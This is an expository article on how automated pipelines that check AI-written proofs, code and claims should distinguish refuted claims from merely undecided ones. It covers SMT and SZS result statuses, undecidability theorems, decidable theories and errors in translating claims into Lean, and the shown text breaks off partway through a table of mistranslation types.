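# Telling false claims from unproven ones when AI output is checked automatically

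## How AI outputs are checked and the ways a check can end

AI systems write mathematical proofs, programs, calculations and factual statements far faster than people can check them, so developers use other programs to do much of the checking. Each of these programs tries to determine whether a claim, meaning a statement in the AI's output whose truth is in question, is true. It may search for a proof or a counterexample, or compare the claim with a set of rules or documents. Developers usually chain several of these programs into a verification pipeline, which ends in a decision, such as showing the answer to a user or sending it back for another attempt.

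A check can prove a claim, refute it, or leave it undecided. A claim may be left undecided because the search runs out of time, the translation into a formal language fails, or the check never starts. Many pipelines record only a pass or a reject, so they reject undecided claims along with claims that a counterexample has shown to be false. How much harm this does depends on how often true claims end up undecided, which depends on how the pipeline's stages work.

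### The stages of a pipeline

Suppose a model helping a student writes, "Since n² + n is always even, you can split the counters into two equal groups." The pipeline first has to extract a checkable claim, in this case that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Many sentences contain no checkable claim. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, split error-free model-written solutions into 15,082 steps and set aside 2,298 as declarations, which are sentences like "Let x = 5" that introduce a symbol and assert nothing that could be false. Some pipelines involve people here, such as the one in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which has Extract, Verify and Prove stages with human gates and audits.

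Next, a language model translates the claim into a formal statement, because a proof checker cannot process English. The statement is often written in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, which a small core program (the kernel) checks. In *HERMES* (2025), the translating model writes the statement with a placeholder for the proof. Lean compiles it, which catches syntax errors and undefined terms. A model then translates the formal statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original sentence. If the two do not match, the system tries again, up to a limit the user sets. A formal statement can pass both checks and still differ in meaning from the claim, an error known as mistranslation.

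In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a language model then searches for a proof by editing a Lean file. Lean compiles every edit and returns the errors and whatever remains to prove. When the model submits its file, a separate validator compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects it if it contains unfinished steps or added assumptions. The loop continues until the validator accepts a submission or the money for that problem runs out.

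A search for a refutation can run alongside the search for a proof. The simplest kind tries numbers in the claim, looking for one that makes it false. Another kind asks the prover to prove the negation of the formal statement. Cornish and colleagues do this, and they record one of four outcomes for each step: Proved, Refuted, AF-Fail (the translating model produced no usable formal statement) and Inconclusive. Inconclusive covers searches that found neither a proof nor a refutation, as well as cases where the prover's output did not compile or the prover altered the statement instead of proving it as given.

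The pipeline must then combine these results into one decision and act on it. An accepted proof means pass and a counterexample means reject. Any other result needs a policy. The two crudest are to fail closed, which treats an unfinished check as a rejection, and to fail open, which treats it as a pass. Choosing the next action requires more detail than "reject" provides. *Magenta* (2026) argues, about its own loop between a model and Lean, that a failed verification alone gives no basis for choosing between repairing the proof and redoing the mathematics. Repairing the proof wastes effort if the answer was wrong, and redoing the mathematics discards a good answer if only the proof was at fault.

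### Proof, refutation, soundness and completeness

A proof is a finite list of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. A refutation is a checked demonstration that a statement is false. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every whole number. Refuting a claim that a number with a certain property exists requires showing that every number lacks that property, which is a proof of the claim's negation.

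A checker is sound if it never accepts a false statement, and complete if it accepts every true one. These come apart easily. A program that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and a program that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Proof checkers such as Lean's kernel aim at soundness, and their job is easy in one respect: given a finished proof, they go through it line by line and stop. The incompleteness enters with the search. Somebody or something has to find the proof before the kernel can check it, and the search can miss a proof that exists. (For some classes of statement no program can find the answer in every case, which is a stronger limit.)

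This is why a "yes" from a sound checker is more informative than no answer. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a prover finds proofs for half of the true ones. It answers "yes" 40 times and is right each time. It returns nothing for the other 60, of which 40 are true, so rejecting all 60 would throw out two true claims for every false one. Now add a counterexample search that catches half of the 20 false claims. Fifty claims remain undecided, 40 true and 10 false, so 80 percent of them are true, the same share as at the start. Because the two searches are equally strong, the lack of a verdict is no evidence either way. If the prover were much stronger than the counterexample search, the lack of a verdict would be some evidence against the claim.

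Strong systems also leave some cases unresolved. Moalla and colleagues ran h1, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, on 100 research problems that mathematicians had already solved. It solved 78 and ended without an accepted proof on the other 22, although answers existed. Cornish and colleagues allow for such failures by counting only accepted proofs and refutations as evidence that a translation went wrong, so a weak prover can make their estimate of the error rate too low but never too high.

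### Four statements

Four statements about whole numbers show how differently such searches can go.

**(A) n² + n is always even.** This is true because n² + n = n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive integers, one of which must be even.

**(B) n² + n + 41 is always prime.** The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53 and ending with 1,601. At n = 40 it gives 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the statement is false. Anyone who tries the numbers in order from 0 finds this counterexample on the forty-first attempt.

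**(C) n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor greater than 1.** This statement is false, but it first fails at a 52-digit value of n. For n = 1, the numbers are 10 and 131,081, which share no such factor. The blog Programming Praxis set the statement as an exercise in 2020 and used the first counterexample as the title, *8424432925592889329288197322308900672459420460792433*. One reader tested every n up to 10,000,000 and found no exception. At a billion tests a second, testing every n from 1 upward would take about 2.7 × 10³⁵ years to reach the counterexample.

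A smaller relative of C shows where the failure comes from. Frenkel and Pelikán (2016), in *On the greatest common divisor of the value of two polynomials*, start from a competition problem about n² + 3 and (n + 1)² + 3. For n = 1 to 5 these share no factor, but for n = 6 they are 39 and 52, which share 13. Any common factor must divide their difference, 2n + 1. It must therefore also divide 4(n² + 3) − (2n − 1)(2n + 1), and that expression equals 13 whatever n is. So the greatest common factor is always 1 or 13, and it is 13 once in every 13 consecutive values of n. For statement C, a 52-digit prime takes the place of 13:

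8936582237915716659950962253358945635793453256935559

Exactly one n fails in each run of that length, and the first failure comes about 94 percent of the way through the first run. Vardi and Wagon list it and the later failures in *A010034*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Programming Praxis explains that finding the first failure took number theory. A computer can confirm it almost at once by working out the common factor of the two 883-digit numbers.

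**(D) x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers.** This is true, and is the exponent-3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some sums miss by only one, such as 6³ + 8³ = 728, which is one less than 9³, and 9³ + 10³ = 1,729, which is one more than 12³. The classical proof, which goes back to Euler, shows that any solution would lead to a smaller one. Repeating this step would produce smaller and smaller solutions forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers.

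### One result for a false statement and a true one

All four claims now go to a modest pipeline. Its prover can rearrange algebra and split a claim into cases by remainder (n even, n odd, and so on). Its counterexample search tries ten million cases, which for D covers every pair x and y up to about 4,470.

| Statement | In fact | Proof search | Counterexample search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | proof found | none found |
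| B | false | no proof | n = 40 |
| C | false | no proof | none found |
| D | true | no proof | none found |

The rows for C and D are the same, although C is false and D is true. The prover finds no proof of C because none exists, and the search misses the counterexample because it lies far beyond the ten million cases checked. D has no counterexample, but the prover cannot find its proof. Checking remainders cannot settle D, because for any divisor m, the numbers x = m, y = 1 and z = 1 satisfy the equation up to a multiple of m, so there is never a contradiction.

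A rule whose only input is "no proof, no counterexample" has to treat C and D alike. If it rejects both, it rejects a correct output (a false rejection), and if it accepts both, it accepts a wrong one (a false acceptance). No rule can avoid both errors without information that distinguishes C from D.

A better pipeline would settle both. Lean's mathematical library already contains a proof of D, and a program that knows the method behind C can compute the counterexample. But harder claims would remain undecided. Moalla and colleagues also ran their system on 236 formal statements selected as open problems. It settled eight, which is remarkable for research mathematics, and exposed several mistranslations, but most of the 236 stayed undecided.

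### Sat, unsat and unknown

Researchers in automated reasoning have had names for these endings for decades. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula. To check a claim, a pipeline usually uses the solver to search for a counterexample, which for D would be positive whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³. The common standard for these solvers, SMT-LIB (2026), defines three answers. "Sat" means the solver has found such values, which would refute D. "Unsat" means it has established that there are none, which would prove D. "Unknown" means the search was inconclusive, because of resource limits, the solver's incompleteness or something else.

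The standard lets a pipeline ask why a solver answered "unknown", and the predefined replies include "memout" (out of memory) and "incomplete". It also has an optional resource limit, and a solver that cannot decide within the limit must answer "unknown". Raising the limit may change that answer to "sat" or "unsat", so "unknown" describes only one run under one limit. A solver may still return a set of values on request after "unknown", as it does after "sat", but those values are required to satisfy the formula only after "sat". A pipeline that treats values returned after "unknown" as a counterexample may therefore reject a true claim.

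A solver that runs out of time leaves the answer "unknown", even if a solution exists. *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota, 2026) reports that four leading solvers, cvc5, MathSAT, Yices 2 and Z3, all ran out of time after three minutes on x³ + y³ + z³ = 79, where x, y and z are whole numbers that may be negative. One solution is −19, 35 and −33, whose cubes are −6,859, 42,875 and −35,937. The paper's own solver, which uses tighter bounds on powers, found it in about 20 seconds.

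With 310 in place of 79, there is no solution. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so three cubes can never add up to a number that leaves 4, as 310 does. Despite this two-line proof, SMT-LIB's *STC_0310.smt2* (2022), the page for this test problem, lists "unknown" for every solver that tried it at the annual solver competition in 2022, 2024 and 2025. Most ran for about 1,200 seconds, but SMTInterpol stopped after less than half a second, so a lack of time is very unlikely to explain its "unknown".

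Statement D is similarly difficult. *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* (Jovanović, 2026) uses its equation, over all whole numbers, to illustrate a class of problems that no program can decide in general. In a discussion thread that azhenley (2026) started, a commenter jokingly announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Z3. The program gave Z3 600 milliseconds to find a counterexample to D and printed "Theorem true" unless the answer was "sat". D is true, so the printed conclusion was correct, but the same code applied to C, which is false, would also print "Theorem true" whenever the solver timed out.

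### The SZS statuses

"Unknown" can describe many different situations. *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software* (Sutcliffe, 2008) sets out a more precise vocabulary for programs that pass logical results to one another. It has one list of statuses for what a program has established and another for why it has established nothing.

The statuses for success describe how a conjecture relates to a set of axioms. They rely on the idea of a model, a situation in which all the axioms hold. For example, the axioms might be that every nurse on the ward has a key and that Ana is a nurse on the ward.

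| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | the conjecture holds in every model of the axioms | Ana has a key |
| CounterTheorem | its negation holds in every model | Ana has no key |
| NoConsequence | it holds in some models and fails in others | Ana works nights |
| CounterSatisfiable | it fails in at least one model | Ana has no key; Ana works nights |

CounterSatisfiable means that the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, which is weaker than saying that the axioms make it false. The status covers both "Ana has no key", which contradicts the axioms, and "Ana works nights", which may well be true but which the axioms leave open. Sutcliffe recommends that provers report either Theorem or CounterSatisfiable for ordinary problems with a conjecture, and every such problem has exactly one of these two statuses. A pipeline that translates CounterSatisfiable as "false" will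 therefore label as false claims that its axioms leave open. To tell the two cases apart, it must also test whether the negation follows from the axioms.

Contradictory axioms cause a different problem. They have no models, so every conjecture counts as a Theorem, including the absurd ones. The current version of the list, TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, adds ContradictoryAxioms to the recommended reports. (TPTP is a library of test problems for theorem provers.)

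With the usual axioms of arithmetic, A and D are Theorems and B and C are CounterTheorems. A program may fail to discover this, and then the other list applies:

- **Timeout:** the time limit ran out. A longer run might settle the claim.
- **GaveUp:** the program stopped of its own accord, either because its methods are incomplete or because it cannot process that type of problem. More time may not help.
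- **InputError:** something was wrong with the input, such as its syntax or its types. In an AI pipeline the likely culprit is the translation, and the claim itself has had no test.
- **NotTried:** the program has not attempted the problem, perhaps because earlier claims used up the budget.

None of these outcomes is evidence of a counterexample. A pipeline should respond to them differently, and logging them all as "failed" loses the information needed to do so.

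Sutcliffe also separates "no success" from "failure". Failure means that the program completed its attempt and could not establish a result. "No success" is broader and also covers a program that is still running or has not started, so a claim marked NotTried counts as "no success" but not as a failure. Even a failure does not show that the claim is false, since the modest prover fails on D, which is true.

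The vocabulary also covers systems that give an answer they haven't established. The status Assumed takes two entries, first the reason the real answer is unknown and then the answer the system has adopted in its place. The joke program would have to report its result on D as Assumed(Timeout, Theorem). A pipeline that rejected D after the same timeout would have to write Assumed(Timeout, CounterSatisfiable), so anyone reading the log could see that it hadn't found a counterexample.

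## What no checker can decide

Better provers and counterexample searches would settle C, D and many harder claims, but not every claim. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), the problem of finding a procedure that determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no such procedure exists. Given enough time, a program can confirm any valid formula, but no program can identify every invalid one.

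### Valid formulas and the halting problem

First-order logic builds statements from "for every", "there is", "and", "or", "not" and "if", together with symbols for objects, relations and functions. A formula is valid if it is true whatever its symbols stand for. For example, "If someone trusts everyone, then everyone has someone who trusts them" is valid, but its converse is not, because it is false when there are just two people and each trusts only themselves.

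Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every valid formula has a proof. This completeness theorem makes deciding validity the same problem as deciding provability, as Church noted in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). It also lets a program list the valid formulas. The program generates every finite string of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each string is a correct proof, and prints the last formula of each proof it finds. Every valid formula eventually appears. A set is semi-decidable if some program confirms each of its members in this way, even if that program runs forever on everything else.

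A program can list all the valid formulas. If another could list all the invalid ones, running both would settle every formula, since each must appear on one of the lists. Turing (1936) ruled this out in *On Computable Numbers*. He first showed that no machine can determine, for every machine M, whether M ever prints a 0. For each M, he then wrote a formula meaning that M's rules and starting position imply that a 0 eventually appears, and he proved that this formula is provable exactly when M prints a 0. A procedure for deciding provability would therefore also decide which machines print a 0, which is impossible. Church reached the same conclusion from a different unsolvable problem he had found in arithmetic.

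The halting problem, the modern version of Turing's problem about machines, is to decide whether a program ever stops. Grädel and Pakusa (2016) give a short proof in *Algorithmic Model Theory* that no program solves it. Suppose a program N halts on the code of exactly those programs that run forever when given their own code, and run N on its own code. If N halts, it is one of the programs that run forever on their own code, so it does not halt. If N runs forever, it is one of the programs on which it should halt, so it halts. Both cases are contradictory, so N cannot exist. The proof doesn't require N to halt on any other program, so it shows that the set of programs that run forever on their own code is not even semi-decidable.

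### Searching for a proof and a refutation together

A pipeline usually needs to know whether a statement S follows from particular axioms, such as those of arithmetic. Turing described a machine that produces all provable formulas one after another and watches for either a given formula or its negation. As a procedure for S, it looks like this:

1. Take the next string in a list of all finite strings of symbols.
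2. If the string is a correct proof of S from the axioms, stop and report "proved".
3. If it is a correct proof of not-S, stop and report "refuted".
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Suppose the axioms are consistent, meaning they never prove both S and not-S, and that a program can recognise them. The procedure then halts exactly when the axioms prove either S or not-S, because any such proof is a finite string that appears somewhere in the list. If they prove neither, the procedure runs forever. It can never report "neither", because at every stage there are longer strings still to check.

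With the usual axioms of arithmetic, this procedure would eventually give the right answer for all four of statements A to D, but it would be useless in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and few interesting proofs are that short. Real provers choose their steps far more cleverly, but even they cannot settle a statement when neither it nor its negation has a proof.

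Turing remarked that if every formula or its negation were provable, his machine would solve the Entscheidungsproblem by listing proofs until it found a proof of the formula or of its negation. The same search works for any complete set of axioms, meaning one that proves or refutes every statement in its language. It halts on every statement, so the theory is decidable.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, shows that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic contains a statement that it can neither prove nor refute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Logicians call such a statement independent of the axioms.

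Gödel's proof constructs the statement explicitly. He assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "x is the code of a proof of formula y" becomes a relation between numbers that a program can check. He then constructed a sentence G that the axioms prove equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G". If the axioms proved G, some number would code that proof. The axioms would also prove this by calculation and so refute G, which would make them inconsistent. If consistent axioms refuted G, they would prove that a proof of G exists when none does. Consistency alone does not rule out this second case, but Rosser modified the sentence so that it does.

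The alternating search runs forever on G. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has another independent sentence, and the same happens after every further addition. Independence is always relative to a set of axioms, so the label "unprovable" is incomplete without the name of the system.

### When unprovable means true

A search can confirm that a statement is logically valid. If a claim says that every whole number passes some computable test, a search can confirm that the claim is false by running the test on each number until one fails. Statement B has this form, and n = 40 refutes it.

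Suppose that "every number n passes this test" is false. Then some particular number fails, and a finite calculation shows that it fails. Even very weak axioms of arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation, so they refute the claim. Proving that a claim of this form is independent of sound axioms that include basic arithmetic therefore proves that it is true, because the axioms would refute it if it were false. The sentence G has this form, since it amounts to "every number fails to code a proof of G", so G is true if the axioms are consistent.

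Building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no general method can determine whether an equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication has a whole-number solution. A corollary, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that for any formal system that proves no false claims of existence, some equations have no solution but the system cannot prove it. A pipeline that rejects "this equation has no solution" for lack of a proof in that system will be wrong about every such equation.

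If a claim that some number passes a computable test is true, running the test on a number that passes proves it. An independent claim of this form, meaning one that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, is therefore false.

Many statements fit neither pattern. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at 0. To build one, write a number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 4, the sequence goes 4, 26, 41, 60, and it reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. No finite calculation could show that a sequence never ends, so a search for failures could not refute Goodstein's theorem even if it were false. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms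 for whole numbers, cannot prove the theorem. Goodstein's proof uses methods stronger than those axioms allow.

The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. This doesn't indicate whether the hypothesis is true.

A timeout does not support any of these inferences, because it does not prove that a statement is independent of the axioms. Proving independence requires reasoning from outside the system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that a system cannot prove some statement also shows that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

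### A false claim with no finite counterexample

The claim "every one-to-one function from a set to itself is onto" is true for every finite set. One-to-one means that different inputs give different outputs, and onto means that every element of the set is the output for some input. On a set of five elements, a one-to-one function has five different outputs, so every element is an output.

It is false that every one-to-one function from a set to itself is also onto. On the whole numbers from 0 upward, the function that sends n to n + 1 is one-to-one, but it sends nothing to 0. Every counterexample is on an infinite set.

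Now suppose a counterexample search tries all functions on sets of one element, then two, then three. By the time it reaches ten elements it has ten billion functions to examine. Of these, 3,628,800 are one-to-one, and all of those are onto. The search can continue for as long as anyone likes and will never find an exception, although the claim is false. (Grädel and Pakusa use the name "infinity axiom" for a formula that is true in some structure but in no finite one. "f is one-to-one and not onto" is an example.)

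The alternating search does no better with only the rules of logic. It finds no proof of the claim, because it is false for the whole numbers, and no proof of the negation, because the claim is true for any finite set. But a prover with axioms about whole numbers can refute the claim in a few lines by showing that the function n + 1 never outputs 0.

A decision method also exists for this formula. Grädel and Pakusa cite a difficult theorem of Michael Rabin's, which implies that validity is decidable for formulas with a single one-input function and any number of one-place properties. With two such functions, validity is undecidable. So a finite search can fail forever on a claim that another method settles.

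### Claims about finite structures

The problem remains undecidable even if a pipeline restricts itself to finite sets, which are enough to describe many real subjects, including databases and staff rotas. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can determine, for every first-order formula, whether some finite structure makes it true. The result holds even if the formulas use only one two-place relation, such as "x trusts y".

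Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, checked a proof of this theorem in the proof assistant Coq. They started from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about pairs of strings. Given a list of pairs, such as 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, the task is to determine whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. The sequence 1/101, 011/11, 10/00, 011/11 is a solution because the top and bottom both spell 101110011. Anyone can check a proposed solution, but no program can determine for every list of pairs whether a solution exists, since there is no limit on how long the shortest one might be. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling turn each puzzle into a formula that is true in some finite structure exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could decide whether such a structure exists for every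 formula could also decide every puzzle.

Restricting to finite structures also reverses the asymmetry. Over all structures, a program can list the valid formulas. Over finite structures, it can list the formulas that fail, by generating every finite structure and testing the formula in each. It cannot also list the formulas that hold in every finite structure, because the two lists together would decide which formulas hold, and that problem is undecidable. So no proof system whose proofs a program can check will prove all of these formulas and no others. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling point out that various natural problems about databases are undecidable for the same reason.

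### Claims about programs

When an AI system writes code, the natural claim to check is that the program does what its author intended. Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. Suppose one could. For any program M, we could write a new program that first runs M with no input, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input by a method known to work. If M halts, the new program sorts correctly, though perhaps slowly. If M never halts, the new program never returns anything. Checking the new program would therefore tell us whether M halts, and no program can determine that for every M. Testing has the same problem, because if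 the new program has returned nothing after an hour, M may be about to finish or may be in an endless loop.

Every automatic checker for arbitrary programs therefore accepts some incorrect programs, rejects some correct ones or leaves some without a verdict. Grädel and Pakusa add that this does not prevent anyone from proving a given program correct. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs.

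The direction in which a search can succeed varies a good deal from one kind of claim to another:

| Claim | Can a search always confirm it when true? | Can a search always refute it when false? |
|---|---|---|
| This formula holds in every structure | yes | no |
| This formula holds in every finite structure | no | yes |
| Every whole number passes this computable test | no | yes |
| Some whole number passes this computable test | yes | no |
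| This program halts on this input | yes | no |
| This program halts on every input | no | no |

### Decidable theories and their price

Some kinds of claim do have a method that always finishes with the right answer. Tarski's *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, first published in 1948, defines a decision method for a class of sentences as one that determines in a finite number of steps whether any given sentence belongs to the class. The definition sets no limit on the number of steps.

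**Propositional logic** combines statements that are either true or false, using only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. A program can decide whether a formula is always true by trying every combination of truth values. Ten statements give 1,024 combinations. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. Modern solvers skip most of this work on many practical formulas, but they still run out of time on others.

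**Presburger arithmetic** covers whole numbers with addition but without multiplication of one variable by another. It can express "every number is even or odd", and it can express 3x as x + x + x, but it cannot express statement D. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the theory is complete, so the alternating search would always halt on it. The price is severe. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes more than

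2^(2^(cn))

steps. When cn is 5 this is about 4.3 billion, and when cn is 10 it is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Each increase of 1 in cn squares the bound. Fischer and Rabin proved the same bound for the length of the shortest proofs, so a lucky guess at the proof would not help, because even writing it down would take too long. The very hard sentences alternate "for every" and "there is" many times. Checks on program code, such as whether an array index stays in range, seldom do this, and provers such as Lean include procedures for simple Presburger formulas.

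**The arithmetic of the real numbers**, with both addition and multiplication, is decidable too. Alfred Tarski's method removes "for every" and "there is" one at a time. For example, "some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer contains x. So "for every b, some x satisfies x² + bx − 1 = 0" becomes "for every b, b² + 4 ≥ 0", which is true. Statement D is difficult because it requires whole numbers. Over the reals, x = 1, y = 1 and z = ∛2 solve its equation.

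Tarski's own method needed too much computation to be practical, as Collins noted in *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (1975), which introduced a faster one. There are limits to how fast such methods can get. MathWorld lists a 1988 paper by Davenport and Heintz titled "Real Quantifier Elimination Is Doubly Exponential". The computer scientist Albert Meyer pointed out that Presburger arithmetic is computationally harder than the theory of the reals, although its decidability is much simpler to prove.

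Some restricted forms of first-order logic are also decidable. If every formula of a given form that is true in some structure is also true in a finite one, a program can search for a proof and a finite counterexample at the same time, and one search must succeed. Grädel and Pakusa show that this works for formulas that use relations and only two variables. With three variables, the problem is undecidable again.

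### What a timeout leaves open

"Undecidable" has two meanings in logic. A single statement is undecidable in a system if the system's axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. A class of statements is undecidable if no one program gives the right answer for all of them. Neither meaning describes a claim that a pipeline has simply left undecided. The second never applies to a single claim, because if the claim is either true or false, then a program that always prints "true" or one that always prints "false" must be correct, although it may be hard to know which.

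No algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, but a prover settles statement A immediately. When a prover times out in an undecidable theory like this one, the claim may still have a short proof, as happened with x³ + y³ + z³ = 310. Timeouts can also occur in a decidable theory such as Presburger arithmetic, where some sentences would take longer to decide than any computer could run.

If a search for a proof of an arithmetical claim stops after ten minutes without finding one, the log contains the same entry whatever the reason for the failure. There may be a proof that the search would have found in the eleventh minute, or one too long for any computer to write out. The claim may be false, with a counterexample as remote as the one for C. It may also be independent of the axioms, in which case no amount of time would have been enough.

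For first-order logic, and for any consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic, no computable rule gives a length within which a statement's proof must appear if one exists. With such a rule, a program could try every proof up to that length and report "not provable" if none succeeded. That would decide provability, which is impossible in these systems. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no computable rule gives a safe size at which to stop looking for finite counterexamples either.

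Some theories are decidable, which means that a procedure exists that will eventually settle any statement in them. A pipeline can often recognise from the symbols in a formal statement that it belongs to such a theory. If a statement only adds and compares whole numbers, a complete procedure will eventually reach an answer, so a timeout means only that it needed more time. If the statement multiplies variables together, more time is not guaranteed in general to produce an answer.

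## Turning an output into a statement a machine can check

Provers and counterexample searches work on formal statements, so their results apply to an AI system's output only if the formal statement means the same as the claim. Translation takes five steps: isolating the claim, adding its unstated assumptions, writing the formal statement, testing that it is well formed, and testing that it means the same as the claim. A failure at any step leaves the claim untested. For example, two triangles may be congruent even if a translator cannot express "these two triangles are congruent" in Lean.

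### From a sentence to a formal statement

Suppose a model writes, "If n friends split a £60 bill equally, each pays 60/n pounds, and that covers the bill." The claim to isolate is that n shares of 60/n pounds add up to 60 pounds.

When isolating a claim, a translator can leave out an error if it takes in too much of the argument at once. A solution might read, "x = 3, so x² = 6, so x is odd." A prover that receives only "if x = 3, then x is odd" will prove it, and the pipeline will miss the false step x² = 6. To avoid this, *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each proof into single inferences before translating any of them.

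Questions cause a different problem, because "Find the largest n such that..." is neither true nor false. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a model competition questions without their answers. When the model translated each question in one go, it wrote a guessed answer into 70.9 percent of its theorem statements, even with feedback on its drafts. Their system usually states that an answer exists without naming one, and it guessed in 2.7 percent. A pipeline that checks a finished answer has to put that answer into the formal statement. If the translator substitutes a guess, the verdict applies to the guess instead of the answer being checked.

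The sentence about the bill leaves two assumptions unstated. There must be at least one friend, and a share need not be a whole number of pounds. Readers supply both without noticing, but the formal statement has to contain them:

```
theorem split_bill (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : (60 / n : ℚ) * n = 60 := by
  sorry
```

Here ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, which start at 0, and hn names the assumption that n is positive. The ℚ makes Lean calculate with fractions. The word "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

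Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe* that Lean can express much of number theory and algebra but may struggle with geometry and combinatorics. A correct proof step may therefore be left without a formal statement just because it is about geometry.

The next test is whether the statement compiles. Returning Lean's errors to the translator makes more statements pass, but it can also make them less faithful, because the translator can remove an error by dropping an awkward hypothesis. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 university-level statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Its translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but only 57.7 percent of the statements had translations that also passed a test of meaning. Of the 67 translations that compiled but failed that test, at least two of three human reviewers confirmed 54 as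 real errors. Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in compilation, and nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning.

### Refuting a true claim

If the translator leaves out the assumption that n is positive, the statement about the bill still compiles. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so when n = 0 the left-hand side is 0 × 0 = 0, not 60. A counterexample search that starts from 0 refutes the statement on its first attempt. The refutation is correct but doesn't bear on the original claim, which assumes that at least one friend is splitting the bill. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists this missing condition among the common errors in Lean benchmarks.

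The translator could also keep the condition and leave out the ℚ. Lean then divides whole numbers and discards the remainder, so 60/7 is 8, and 8 × 7 is 56, not 60. The search refutes the statement at n = 7. Because seven is an ordinary number of friends, someone who looked only at the counterexample might believe it. Checking the arithmetic against the original sentence, where each friend pays about £8.57, exposes the mistake.

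### Proving a false claim

Mistranslation can also make a false claim appear proven. For example, the claim "Spending b pounds from an account that holds a pounds never leaves a negative balance" is false, since spending £3 from an account that holds £2 leaves −£1. If the translator makes a and b natural numbers, the formal statement is a − b ≥ 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and Lean accepts a proof immediately. With integers instead, the same search would have found the counterexample.

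Contradictory hypotheses do more damage because they make every conclusion provable, as contradictory axioms do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One hypothesis was meant to state that no number smaller than N is a period of a certain sequence. The translator's version was easy to disprove in Lean, so no case satisfied the hypotheses and the theorem had a trivial proof.

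A single bad definition can let a checker accept a refutation of a true statement and a proof of a false one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, gives the example of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The first version of the definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But in x² + x + 1, the coefficient of x³ is 0, which is even. Every polynomial has zero coefficients beyond its degree, so none satisfied the definition. Lean could therefore refute "some polynomial has only odd coefficients", which is true, and prove "every polynomial with only odd coefficients equals 7", which is false. The corrected version requires only the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree to be odd.

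### Errors in a reviewed collection

The collection contains 7,559 statements: 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved problems and 2,994 supporting statements. Human reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, but contributors have still found and fixed 291 mistranslations. *Formal Conjectures* sorts these into three levels. At the translation level, the source is accurate and explicit, and the formalizer made the mistake. At the underspecified level, the source is accurate but leaves out a detail. At the source level, the source differs from what its author intended.

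| Level | Type | Fixed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | a misplaced bracket changes what a formula means |
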